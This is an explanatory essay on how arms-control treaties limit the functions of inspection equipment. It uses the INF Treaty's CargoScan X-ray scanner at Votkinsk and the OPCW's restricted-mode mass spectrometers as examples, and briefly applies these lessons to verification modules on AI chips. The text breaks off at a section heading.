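# Requirement creep in negotiated monitoring equipment, and how a treaty could keep AI verification hardware to a short function list

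## Why states negotiate what monitoring equipment can do

Many arms-control agreements allow states to send inspectors to one another's military sites. The inspectors bring equipment such as tape measures, cameras and radiation detectors, and sometimes set up a permanent installation at a factory gate. States negotiate over this equipment in detail because a device that helps check compliance can often also collect information the other side wants to keep secret. The result is usually a list, attached to the treaty, of what inspectors may bring and how they may use it.

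Monitoring is part of verification, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) defines as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. Most of the information comes from satellites, radars and other systems that a state operates from outside the other's territory. Inspections on the ground came later. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first agreement to include extensive inspections on both American and Soviet soil. START, signed in 1991 to limit long-range nuclear forces, and New START, in force from 2011, continued the practice.

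The state that sends inspectors is the *inspecting party*, and the state that receives them is the *inspected party*. In a reciprocal treaty each state is both, and the two can carry out nearly equal numbers of inspections. In New START's first eleven months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

### What goes on the list

START's equipment list fills twenty pages in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*. An American team on an ordinary inspection could bring five 30-metre measuring tapes, ten plumb bobs, two cameras, one package of lens tissue and eight packs of film (a Soviet team could bring two packs). The annex also required inspectors to measure each dimension at least twice and average the two results if they were within one per cent of each other. An inspector could look through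 the camera's viewfinder to confirm that the object was in the frame and in focus, but one of the inspected party's escorts took the picture.

States negotiate equipment in detail because inspectors may use a device only as the agreed text allows. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, which covers permanent monitoring posts at missile facilities, gave the inspecting party the right to install "the equipment listed in this Section". A list also lets states argue about equipment during negotiations, before an inspection team arrives with an unfamiliar device. Under the INF Treaty, escorts examined equipment each time it entered the country, to satisfy both sides that it "cannot perform functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". They impounded anything unconnected with those requirements until the team left the country. The word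 "cannot" makes the test depend on what a device is physically able to do, regardless of how inspectors intend to use it.

### The terms, on one camera

INF inspection teams carried Polaroid cameras so that the inspection report could include a picture of any building that did not match its description in the treaty documents. The escort took two photographs, and each side kept one.

A *function* is one thing the parties agree the equipment will do. The Polaroid's one function here is to make a print of the object the inspector has pointed out. The *function list* is the treaty text that names the permitted functions and their limits.

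A digital camera that replaces the Polaroid might also store thousands of images and transmit them by radio. Storage and transmission are both *capabilities*, meaning things the equipment is physically able to do, whether or not the parties agreed to them. An *excess function* is a capability that the agreed inspection task does not need. If the task is to produce one print for the report, storage and transmission are both excess. An unattended camera that watches a factory gate and reports every hour needs both, but a microphone on the same circuit board may be excess.

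The *trusted base* is all the hardware, software and keys that must work as described for the result to be believed. For the Polaroid, this is a lens, a shutter and a pack of film, while for the digital camera it is an image sensor, a processor, its software and the memory. If the digital camera signs its images so that anyone can detect later changes, the trusted base also includes the secret signing key.

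Both added capabilities reduce the inspected party's secrecy. The Polaroid leaves a print that the escort has seen and holds a copy of, while the digital camera may keep images the escort never saw, including whatever was in the background. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the fairly specific information a state needs for verification from the information it would like for intelligence, which can include weapon characteristics and military operations that the treaty does not limit. An excess function could let inspectors collect the second kind of information as well as the first.

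Transmission is the harder case, since an escort cannot see a radio signal. START's negotiators faced a milder version of the problem with the fax machine that monitoring teams could use during engineering surveys. Both parties had to be present to access the machine, an inspector operated it in front of an escort, and the inspected party could check the information for unrelated images before it was sent. That procedure works for sheets of paper, but it would not work for a device that sends data unattended unless the inspected party has some way to know what the device is built to send.

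### Two checks on one device

Both parties have to check what the monitoring equipment can do. In *certification*, the inspected party checks that the equipment reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. In *authentication*, the inspecting party checks that the equipment is genuine and its results are true. The terms come from nuclear verification, and *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines them similarly. An information barrier lets a sensor take a secret measurement but release only an agreed answer. Certification, as Tolk describes it, includes tests for radio, cable and acoustic emissions, and a search for side channels, which are unintended leaks through an incidental feature of the device. For instance, if a detector finishes counting early, an observer can infer that the radioactive source is strong.

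START shows how much checking a single function can take. Inspectors used satellite positioning receivers, which only had to produce a pair of coordinates, to confirm that they were at the right missile silo. The inspected party supplied the receivers, which presumably spared it most of the worry about certification but left the inspectors relying on the other side's equipment. The inspectors therefore tested each receiver near the airport, where it had to give the right position at two reference points, one chosen by the escort and one by the inspection team leader, to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (about 370 metres north to south). The team leader then sealed the two receivers in a case, and an inspector picked one at the silo. These procedures take up about five of the annex's twenty pages.

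However, Tolk warns that performance testing will not detect a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during tests and give altered results in actual use. A doctored receiver could pass its test at the airport and then give false readings at the silo. To rule that out, the inspecting party would want to open the device, read its software and preferably take it home.

Here the two checks conflict. Authentication is easier when the inspecting party can see and handle more of the device. But a device that has been near something secret may still hold traces of it, so the inspected party has good reason to refuse that access. Tolk notes that the inspecting party can no longer take a randomly chosen device to its own laboratory once that device has measured a sensitive item. Certification creates the reverse problem, because the inspected party needs close access to the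 equipment, perhaps with no inspector present. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes this access as a prime opportunity for tampering. Each side would therefore like to be the last to examine the device in private, but only one can be.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, propose a way round this in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. The two parties design the equipment together and build several identical copies. The inspected party certifies all of them. The inspecting party then picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine as thoroughly as it likes. An inspected party that had tampered with some of the copies could not know which would end up in the other side's laboratory. The three concede that the method can become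 cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities "are not well understood".

The parties disagree about access but mostly agree about design. MacArthur and colleagues listed design principles for authentication and for certification, and most of them, including simplicity and "minimal functionality", appeared on both lists. Neither party wants the device to contain a black box, meaning any element that the party does not fully understand. The inspecting party therefore has mixed motives, because more functions would let it collect more information but would also make the equipment harder to authenticate.

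Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that almost thirty years of work on trusted warhead measurement had produced no widely accepted system, partly because it is so hard to show that equipment has no hidden switches or side channels. They built a prototype around the 6502, an old processor with only about 4,200 transistors, designed before anyone imagined using it for sensitive measurements. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) uses analog circuits instead, on the grounds that nobody can yet physically inspect a modern digital chip in full. Analog circuits are less flexible, since measuring something different means physically changing the circuit, but that may be less of a drawback for parties that want to keep a function list short.

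### Requirement creep and function creep

Lists of requirements tend to grow, which engineers call requirements creep. Jones (1996), in *Strategies for managing requirements creep*, counted unstable requirements among the most chronic problems in software development. In Jones's account, the root cause is that many projects try to automate something people only partly understand, though capricious clients are sometimes to blame. The University of Ottawa's software-engineering glossary entry *requirements creep* (2001) adds that the usual result is a system "more expensive and complex than originally intended".

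In a treaty, *requirement creep* is the gradual growth of a device's function list through additions that are each justified separately, without anyone reconsidering the whole list. For example, inspectors with a camera at a factory gate ask for a better lens because of fog. A year later they ask for memory, so that a power cut does not lose a night's pictures, and then for a radio link, so that nobody has to drive out every week to collect the memory. Each request is reasonable, but the inspected party ends up hosting a device it might well have refused if all the functions had been proposed at the start.

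Jones's diagnosis applies fairly well here, since negotiators also write requirements before they have much experience of what they are trying to monitor. But the incentives are worse, because a software client who asks for more normally gets a larger bill, while an inspecting party gets more information and much of the burden falls on the other side as lost secrecy.

*Function creep*, a term from the study of surveillance and technology regulation, is a different problem from requirement creep. Koops's *The Concept of Function Creep* starts from the usual description, the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes, but notes that no earlier paper had examined the concept itself. That description is broad enough to include new hardware. In the narrower sense that matters for treaties, the device stays the same and somebody puts it to a new use. For example, the gate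 camera's owner might start using its pictures to work out the guards' shift pattern, even though no one has added anything to the list.

To limit function creep, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, points to rules on what a system may be used for and regular reassessment of what it is doing. Such rules need someone who can observe the use, and an inspected party cannot observe what foreign analysts do with a photograph. It has a better chance of controlling what the camera can record. Excess functions therefore matter even when nobody uses them, because a capability added through requirement creep can be exploited later through function creep without further negotiation.

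Koops also asks why people call some expansions "creep" and others "innovation", which is also a fair question for treaties. A longer list of functions may be a better one. The complaint about requirement creep is that nobody decided on the longer list as a whole.

### The same state on both sides

In a reciprocal treaty, each state both inspects and is inspected. The same government therefore has reasons to ask for more functions when its own inspectors will use the equipment abroad, and for fewer when foreign inspectors will use it at home. Disagreement over functions need not be between an open country and a secretive one.

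According to the Congressional Research Service, some participants in the American debate over New START asked whether the treaty's monitoring provisions would give the United States enough information about Russian compliance. Others asked whether the same provisions would give Russia too much access to American nuclear forces.

Reciprocity also limits what each side demands. An American delegation that wants a radio-equipped camera at a Russian missile base has to be ready for a Russian one at an American base. MacArthur and colleagues apply this reasoning to an apparent imbalance in which the inspected party insists on total confidence in certification, while the inspecting party asks only for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They expect the inspected party to be discouraged from exploiting its position because it will later be the inspector, and they add that either party can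 veto the design. Their argument assumes that both parties want the agreement to succeed. It would presumably also be weaker where one state has far more to hide than the other, or where only one state is inspected.

### The AI case

Proposals for a treaty on AI raise these questions about a much more complicated object. Governments that agreed to limit the development of large AI models would need some way to check one another's chips. One candidate is a *verification module*, which is hardware in or beside an AI chip that records or reports agreed facts about the chip's use to another party. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes one version, an additional processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that could verify, among other things, a chip's approximate location. The maker's rivals would have little reason to trust that processor. As *Verifying International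 Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, they would have to verify both that the manufactured hardware matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor, or concealed means of access. Scanning only a known part of a chip, such as its security module, is much faster than examining the whole chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a high-performance processor which both sides trust may be difficult to design, while a separate auxiliary processor can be far slower and still do the job. These are reasons to want a module small enough to examine. Small hardware does not guarantee a short function list, however. In the flexible design, the processor's rules are software that its controllers could update, so the module could gain functions after the rivals had finished examining it.

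## How the INF Treaty limited one X-ray scanner

In March 1990 American inspectors began X-raying Soviet missiles at the gate of a factory in Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. Their machine, CargoScan, could produce images through the walls of a railcar and the closed canister inside it. The inspectors needed it to establish one length, and the two governments wrote pages of limits so that it would reveal very little else. The full text of those limits survives, and it even covers the speed of the railcar. The two sides still had a dispute over the machine ten weeks after signing them.

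### Two missiles from one factory

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The intercontinental SS-25 had a longer range and stayed legal. The Votkinsk plant had produced SS-20s and was still producing SS-25s, which were similar but slightly larger. According to The Moscow Times (2012), the Americans worried that the plant might send out a banned SS-20 disguised as an SS-25.

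The missiles left the plant inside launch canisters, so an inspector with a tape measure could learn only the canister's size. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (March 1990), the Americans could choose any eight canisters a year to be opened. That left most missiles unchecked and showed inspectors much of each missile they did check. CargoScan was meant to cover every missile while showing less of each.

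The treaty entered into force in June 1988 and entitled each side to set up permanent monitoring at one of the other's plants within six months. The scanner took far longer. The official history, Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993; chapters hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), records that as of June 1989 Soviet officials had not yet approved the scanner's technical documents, equipment or operating procedures, and that the building was unfinished.

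The two governments settled the rules in Geneva on 21 December 1989, in a document that FAS hosts as the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. Its fifth annex lists the equipment for the two permanent monitoring sites and explains how inspectors may use each item. The Americans monitored the site at Votkinsk, and the Soviets monitored the one at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

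### The permitted picture

CargoScan's task was to measure the missile's second stage, which was the upper of two rocket motors in the SS-20 and the middle of three in the SS-25. The memorandum gives the length of the cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage as 3.07 metres, but gives no matching figure for the SS-20. If that stage was 2.87 metres long, the inspectors needed the machine to detect a difference of 20 centimetres.

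A cable mechanism pulled the railcar along a railway spur past the X-ray source, building up a side view. The memorandum limited both the length and height of this view. The length could be 339 centimetres, made up of the 307 centimetres of the stage, 25 centimetres on the side where imaging began and 7 on the other. The margins allowed for a missile that sat slightly out of position in its railcar and kept the ends of the stage away from the edges of the picture, where the quality might be poor.

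The memorandum barred inspectors from seeing anything within 69.5 centimetres above or below the missile's lengthwise centre line, a band 139 centimetres tall. They received only the two strips beyond this band, out to the top and bottom of the canister. These strips had to include the four points where the curved ends of the motor casing crossed the 69.5-centimetre lines. From those points, an inspector could work out the length of the stage without seeing its interior.

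The annex also fixed the machine's own characteristics. Where it gives two figures, they are for 60-hertz and 50-hertz electrical power.

| Characteristic | Agreed figure |
|---|---|
| Resolution | nominally 7.2 mm per pixel |
| Speed of the railcar | 18 or 15 cm per second, plus or minus 20% |
| X-ray pulses | 60 or 50 per second, three for each pixel |
| Length of each pulse | nominally 4.2 microseconds |
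| Photon energy | up to 9 million electronvolts |
| Dose rate one metre from the source | at most 780 or 670 rads per minute |
| Distance from source to railcar wall | at least 3 metres |
| Width of the most intense part of the beam, at the railcar | at most 1 cm |

At the nominal speed, the railcar moved 9 millimetres in the time the machine needed for three pulses. At the slowest permitted speed, it moved 7.2 millimetres, which is exactly the stated resolution. A slower railcar would have produced a finer picture, so the minimum speed also limited the detail. The whole 339 centimetres took about 20 seconds to pass.

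The resolution was much finer than the task required. A difference of 20 centimetres covers about 28 pixels at 7.2 millimetres each, so a picture several times coarser could probably still have distinguished the two missiles. Some of the permitted detail was therefore an excess function. The negotiators protected the missile mainly by cropping the picture and did little to reduce its resolution.

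Any Soviet scanner at Magna was to have a nominal resolution "not better than 10.0 millimeters". This limited how much detail any scanner there could resolve, whereas the Votkinsk figure describes a particular machine. The Magna limit was never needed under the arrangement of December 1989, because the Soviet side agreed not to install a scanner. The Americans opened every vehicle that could hold a cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, and Soviet inspectors looked inside and measured what they found. Either party could end that arrangement, but the Soviet Union would then have had to describe, before installation began, the design features that stopped its scanner from imaging excluded parts of a missile.

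### Catching a picture that went too far

A 69.5-centimetre limit helps the inspected party only if that party can tell when the inspectors exceed it. The memorandum gave the Soviet side a part in almost every step of the scan.

Soviet staff fixed markers to the outside of the railcar to show where the X-ray beam should start and stop, and they specified the height of the detector array. The American inspectors set the array to that height while the Soviets watched and confirmed the setting. The inspectors then hitched the railcar to the transport system and switched the beam on when the first marker came into view and off at the second. Soviet staff could shield any part of the missile that was off limits. The Americans had to tell the Soviets before turning the machine on, even for a test. The Soviets could measure the beam's power and timing with their own instruments.

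Radiation sensors on the railcar provided an independent check on the edges of the X-ray image. The parties considered ionization chambers, which measure the electric charge that radiation releases in a gas, and thermoluminescent sensors, which store a dose and give it off later as light. The memorandum allowed three months after the scanner's installation for testing both kinds. If the parties could not agree on one, they could use both.

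The sensors stayed in a tamper-resistant container under joint control between scans. Before each scan, an inspector and an escort confirmed that every sensor read zero, then picked two at random and exposed them to a known dose to check the calibration. Soviet staff placed the sensors on the side of the railcar nearest the source, some inside the permitted zone and some outside it, while the Americans watched. Both sides read the sensors after the scan. If the machine had irradiated too large an area, the inspectors had to erase the image from its memory under Soviet observation, scan the railcar again and explain the error in the monthly report.

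This procedure is clever because the inspected party does not need to understand the machine. A sensor stuck to a railcar registers where the X-rays went, whatever the software was doing. However, the procedure protects information less well than it protects the missile, because both sides read the sensors after the scan. By then, any excess image would already exist, and somebody might have seen it on the screen. Erasing it would help only if the machine's memory held the only copy.

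### Equipment that "can perform" something else

CargoScan was one item in a long list. The annex has 36 entries for the Data Collection Center alone, the building from which the Americans ran the Votkinsk post, and identifies most of the items by make and model. They include tape drives, a video digitizer and an IBM industrial computer with a 20-megabyte hard disk. A separate clause allowed the inspecting party to replace listed items with similar ones. Some entries are less precise, such as the "office equipment, as required" allowed at each site.

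An escort could refuse an item because it was not agreed equipment, or because it could do something the inspections did not require. The second ground was the treaty's "cannot perform" test, which the memorandum kept, so an escort could refuse even an item on the list. The inspectors' team leader could argue for the item. If the escort remained unconvinced, the item went back to the aircraft or into locked storage, and the escort and team leader both wrote down their views for their governments to review.

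At the permanent sites, the test applied at every stage, including after installation. If it turned out that equipment "can perform, or does perform" unconnected functions, the inspecting party had to stop using it and take it out of the country. Equipment could fail the test on capability alone, as it could at the airport.

A literal reading of the test would have ruled out all the equipment in the building. A computer that records the dimensions of railcars can also log when the trains run, and nobody can prove that a general-purpose computer is unable to do so. The clause also doesn't specify who must establish what the equipment can do once it is running. It must have depended on the escorts' willingness to interpret it sensibly, which Moscow had a reason to encourage because Soviet inspectors at Magna worked under the same clause.

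The memorandum also set out how cargo reached the site. At least ten days ahead, the inspecting party sent an inventory that matched the contents of every container to an entry in the annex and stated where each major item would go. The inspected party examined the cargo at the airport or at the site. Goods examined at the airport then travelled to the site under both sides' seals. Once both sides had signed a joint inventory, the inspectors could begin installing and using the equipment. They had to give the hosts installation drawings and operating manuals, and discuss these documents with them before relying on them.

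The rule for hand-held radios shows how the test could work for simple equipment. Inspectors who patrolled the perimeter needed to talk to the Data Collection Center. The memorandum let them use their own radios if these had no components that would allow operation on any frequency other than a single agreed one. The inspected party could examine the radios at any time to confirm this. Until suitable radios arrived, the inspected party lent the inspectors its own radios, which stayed under its control.

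A promise to stay on one channel would have required the escorts to listen for violations. Removing the other channels from the hardware let them check compliance by opening it with a screwdriver. This approach could hardly work for CargoScan, because a machine that can X-ray the edge of a missile can also X-ray the middle. The parties had to limit how the scanner was used and watch its operators.

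### One detector in three

American inspectors also had to tell the same two missiles apart at Soviet bases, where they had no X-ray machine. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, another chapter of Harahan's history, explains that American negotiators feared a canister on an SS-25 launcher might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, and warheads emit fast neutrons, so a detector outside the canister could pick up a different pattern for each missile.

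A neutron detector held close to a warhead alarms the warhead's owner, so the memorandum gave the Soviets unusual freedom to examine the detectors. The Americans had to bring in three detectors of the agreed type, and the Soviets chose one to buy. They then had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the type. They could also partly dismantle the other two in front of the Americans for up to five days, using methods that did no damage. Afterwards the Americans tested those two to make sure the examination had not impaired them.

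The purchase eased the conflict between certification and authentication. Soviet engineers could take their own copy apart in private, and because it would never be used in an inspection, nobody had to trust it afterward. As in MacArthur and colleagues' later scheme for identical copies, the side that might have tampered with some copies could not know which one the other side would take apart. The sample was small, though, and later detectors received only the five-day examination with the Americans present. The two approved detectors were kept at the airport in the inspecting party's tamper-proof containers, inside a store that neither side could open alone.

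The parties also had to agree what a normal reading looked like. In the summer of 1989 an American team travelled to one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base for benchmark measurements. Under the procedure described in the memorandum, the Americans picked two missiles of each type from groups of nine. Soviet staff took the readings while the Americans watched, at 57 points on a grid below each canister and 16 along its top and side, with up to 24 extra points by agreement. The Soviet staff took each reading twice, and a third time if the first two differed by more than 30 per cent. The Americans then had one canister of each type opened to confirm that the benchmarks came from the right missiles.

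An ordinary inspection used far fewer points, at most ten below the canister and four above it. If every reading came within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark, the missile counted as an SS-25. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at the site to be opened regardless of the readings, so a cheat who could fool the detector still ran some risk of being caught.

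The memorandum describes the corresponding Soviet detector, the SRPS-2, much more vaguely. It lists the detector's exposure times and power supply but leaves its other characteristics and its whole method of use to later agreement.

### March 1990

The X-ray source, the final part of CargoScan, was installed in January 1990. According to Harahan, American experts tested the system and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered them point by point, citing the treaty and the new memorandum, but the Soviets disagreed.

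Lifflander (2015), one of the American inspectors, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried about what the beam might do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details it might reveal. Lifflander adds that the Americans were under pressure too, because opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, were using the scanner's delay to argue that nobody could verify arms control.

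The agreed figures suggest that a point on the railcar, at the closest permitted distance, would have received roughly a tenth of a rad per scan, which is less than a typical hospital CT scan delivers. On those figures, the worry about the fuel looks overdone. But they assumed that the machine worked as described, and the plant's managers were the ones standing next to the rocket motor.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. Harahan reports that the inspectors made their usual measurements and asked for a scan, which the Soviets refused because they had not agreed that CargoScan was operational. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a nearby inspection building, where the Americans kept it under constant watch while the two governments talked.

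It stayed there for more than a week. Relations at the site remained good, and Lifflander recalls guards putting their weapons on the floor while everyone tossed a foam football around. But the Soviet Defence Ministry had warned of fines for late delivery, and the plant's managers told the Americans the bill had reached $27,000.

On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its right to image the missile, and he asked them to open the canister. They did, and the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages. This suggested an SS-25, since the SS-20 had two. Two more railcars carrying missiles left soon afterwards. The inspectors examined both by hand but could not scan them.

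Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times reported that this was probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and it linked Baker's involvement to fears that critics would use the episode against the new arms agreements both governments hoped to sign that year. The newspaper described the memorandum as more than a year old, but according to the date on the document, it was twelve weeks old.

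The two governments then sent groups of experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look, who represented the US Secretary of Defense on the treaty's implementation commission, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry. The experts spent five days reviewing the scanner's procedures and technical problems with the people who ran the site. They agreed on technical and operational changes to meet the Soviet concerns, and in return the Soviets agreed that the system could start work. By the end of March it was scanning missiles.

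American officials later disagreed among themselves about what had happened. Lifflander says that the United States at the time called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a "violation". But a government report to Congress in March 1993 listed it among the Soviet violations of the treaty. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reproduces the entry, which says that the Soviets objected to American procedures, which "were then modified for Soviet acceptance". Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought the listed violations were militarily insignificant and attributed most of them to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

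### What the detail bought

These accounts are all American, so they give the Soviet case only second-hand. Even so, the Soviet objections concern points on which the memorandum gives little detail.

The tape objection is the clearest example. The text specifies the X-ray pulse to a tenth of a microsecond but describes the computer behind the scanner only as "data processing equipment". It requires inspectors to store images permanently at the portal and make two signed paper copies, but it does not specify the storage medium or how anyone would know that no other copy existed. The Soviets presumably objected because an excess image already copied to tape could be carried off the site even if the machine's memory were erased.

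The joint procedures were deliberately left unfinished. The memorandum required the parties to agree, when the scanner was installed, on criteria for judging whether it was working properly if an image was too poor to use. The three-month period for testing the boundary sensors had also begun only in January, and the time allowed for choosing the system that would detect over-imaging had not run out when the Americans demanded their first scan on 1 March.

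The text capped the dose rate but did not describe the scanner's safety system. The unused provisions for Magna were stricter, requiring complete descriptions of interlocks, warning systems and shielding before installation.

The memorandum's most serious gap was that it did not say when the scanner counted as ready, or who decided. Peterson could cite the rule that inspectors may begin using equipment once both sides have signed the inventory, while the Soviets could cite the unfinished tests and the duty to discuss the manuals before use. The memorandum did cover breakdowns. If the inspectors could not repair the scanner within four hours, the railcar could normally leave without a scan, but it had to wait for the repair if the inspected party had caused the fault. There was no such rule for a flat refusal to let a working scanner operate, and the few dozen inspectors had no means of stopping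 a train.

The memorandum's detail may even have supplied some of the objections. American sources told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets were complaining of technical factors that did not precisely match its description. The machine can fail to match any figure in an annex, so a party that wants more time can always find a mismatch. But the detail also lets a party with an honest worry make a specific complaint that engineers can resolve in five days.

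That is roughly what happened, and it is the best evidence in the text's favour. The Soviets wanted to be sure that the machine photographed no more of the missile than the task required. The memorandum already defined that limit, so the experts did not have to. According to Harahan, the experts' changes left CargoScan able to operate within the memorandum's limits. The Americans gave way on procedure, kept the function they had negotiated, and gained no new one in return. Apart from this incident, Harahan describes a monitoring regime that developed much as its negotiators had intended.

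The text deserves only part of the credit. Both governments wanted further treaties that year, and Baker's letter made the consequences of a stalemate clear. The inspectors could also use a cruder method, having the canister opened, to identify the missile in the disputed railcar without the scanner, so the quarrel never turned into an accusation that the Soviets were smuggling SS-20s. This fallback had its own gap, because the memorandum had left the equipment for measuring a second stage inside an opened canister to later agreement, and the inspectors relied on their eyes and a flashlight.

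Hafemeister links these procedural troubles to the length of the next treaty, START, which grew to 280 pages as negotiators sought more certainty. A longer text would probably have settled the question of the tape, but it would have done less about another weakness of the CargoScan rules, which defined the permitted picture by the dimensions of a single missile. On 25 December 1993 Russia shipped from Votkinsk what it declared to be a training model of a new missile, a silo-based variant in the SS-25's family. According to a 1995 US compliance report quoted in *From the Archive* (2026), Russia refused to let the inspectors use the full range of INF procedures on it. Whatever Russia's reasons, the 307-centimetre measurement in the memorandum was for the SS-25, and the text gave no measurements for any successor.

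## Equipment that can measure more than it may report

CargoScan could X-ray a whole missile, but its operators could look only at strips along the edges of one rocket motor. Many instruments that are good enough for inspections can measure more than the inspections require. The parties can remove the extra capability, keep it but design the device to withhold the results, or leave it working and forbid inspectors to use it.

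The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, does all three. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, so commercial secrets are also at risk. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) sets out what inspectors may bring, from duct tape to mass spectrometers.

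### Absent, suppressed or forbidden

A capability is *absent* if the hardware lacks it. The OPCW's satellite positioning receivers must be "incapable of emitting signals" and unable to connect to other equipment, and its pocket calculators must not be programmable. The inspected party can check this by examining the device before the inspection starts. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody opens or swaps the device. The check fails if a component does more than its label suggests, which is a real risk with modern electronics. Manufacturers often combine a positioning receiver and a radio transmitter on one chip, and switching the transmitter off leaves the capability in the hardware.

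When a capability is *suppressed*, the device still has it but is designed to keep the results from the inspectors. Software usually withholds the results, so the inspected party has to test the device or read its program, and repeat the check whenever the program changes. A bug, a hidden setting or an update can restore the capability without a visible sign. Suppression can also hide something the inspectors needed to see.

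A capability that is *forbidden by procedure* still works normally, and the parties rely on rules about its use. The OPCW's satellite telephones must emit no unauthorised signals without the inspected party's consent, and agreements for particular facilities can restrict other items. Someone must watch the device, or monitor it with instruments, for as long as it is on site. Such rules are easy to write and relax, but an escort may notice a violation only after the information has left the site.

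The same type of equipment can fall into different groups under different treaties. INF inspectors' hand-held radios had components only for the agreed frequency, so they could not use other channels. The OPCW list calls for radios with digital frequency selection, along with a laptop and software to reprogram them, and allows only trained, authorised staff to do so. The OPCW has to comply with radio regulations all over the world, so a radio fixed to one channel would be useless in many places. The host therefore has to rely on a rule about who may reprogram the radios, whereas the Soviets could open an INF radio and check its components.

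The list also covers the digital camera that replaces a Polaroid. The camera must store its files on a removable medium and keep no data after the medium is taken out. It can still store images, but they are all on the memory card, so the two sides can limit their arguments to the card.

Most of the camera's other figures are minimums, including 5 megapixels and 512 megabytes of storage. CargoScan's annex mixed minimums with caps on the dose and the size of the picture. The OPCW list more often sets minimums and leaves much of the limiting to software and site agreements. Its mass spectrometer is the clearest example of this.

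### How the mass spectrometer identifies a chemical

Inspectors use a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer to check whether a sample contains a scheduled chemical, meaning one that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists as a weapon or an ingredient for making one. *Sampling and Analysis Relevant to the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an overview from the OPCW laboratory, describes how inspectors divide the sample into eight portions. The inspected party keeps one as a reference, the inspectors analyse two on site, and they set five aside in case outside laboratories need to repeat the work. They then usually extract the chemicals of interest with a solvent.

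An inspector injects up to two microlitres of the liquid into the gas chromatograph, where it evaporates. A stream of gas carries the vapour through a thin coiled tube, typically tens of metres long, inside an oven that gradually heats up. Some substances cling to the tube's lining more than others, so they come out at different times. The time each one takes is the first evidence of what it is.

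Each substance then enters the mass spectrometer. A beam of electrons strikes the molecules, giving them an electric charge and breaking many into fragments. The instrument sorts the charged pieces by mass and counts those of each mass. Since a given substance breaks up in much the same way every time, the resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum, can be used to identify it.

Software separates the patterns of any substances that came out together and compares each pattern with a library of known patterns. The OPCW's own library holds data on about 5,000 chemicals. According to the OPCW laboratory, the method can usually detect a compound at a few parts per million.

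The instrument records nearly everything that comes out of the tube, not just the scheduled chemicals. At a pesticide plant, that could include the solvents, by-products and half-finished compounds from each stage of production, and a competitor might be able to reconstruct the process from them. An inspector checking only for a nerve agent needs almost none of this data.

### What restricted mode hides

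The OPCW specifications let the software restrict what the instrument measures and shows in each inspection. The software can limit the library to chemicals relevant to the convention, limit the range of masses the instrument records, reduce the sensitivity so that traces do not register, and replace the spectrum on the screen with a statement that a relevant chemical is present or absent.

Skipping a range of masses protects the company better than limiting the library, because nobody can recover data the instrument never recorded. A limited library only prevents the software from naming a substance. If the raw spectrum is still on the disk, a chemist with a larger library could identify the substance after leaving the site. The specifications therefore call for equipment that suppresses the recording of unrelated chemicals as well as their display. They also require that any data in permanent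 memory can stay at the inspected site, in the joint custody of the inspected party and the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat).

The hardware itself must still cover a wide range of masses, from 10 to 500 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one), and the list describes a greater range as "desirable". One reason is presumably that the OPCW also investigates alleged chemical attacks. The OPCW laboratory notes that the analysis in those cases is not limited to scheduled chemicals, so an instrument that had permanently lost its other capabilities would be less useful.

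The OPCW laboratory says that restricted mode may prevent chemists from fully identifying what a sample contains. It also warns that impurities from an industrial process can cause false positives, and that the library may not contain the scheduled chemical that a plant is making. The convention lists some chemicals as whole families, so gaps in the library are hard to avoid.

These two problems are worse when the analyst cannot see the spectrum. With the full data, an experienced analyst might recognise a harmless impurity behind an alarm, or notice an unfamiliar compound that fragments like a nerve agent. An analyst who sees only "present" or "absent" can do neither. The software cannot distinguish a violation missing from its library from a trade secret, so it hides both.

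### Checking the suppression at the airport

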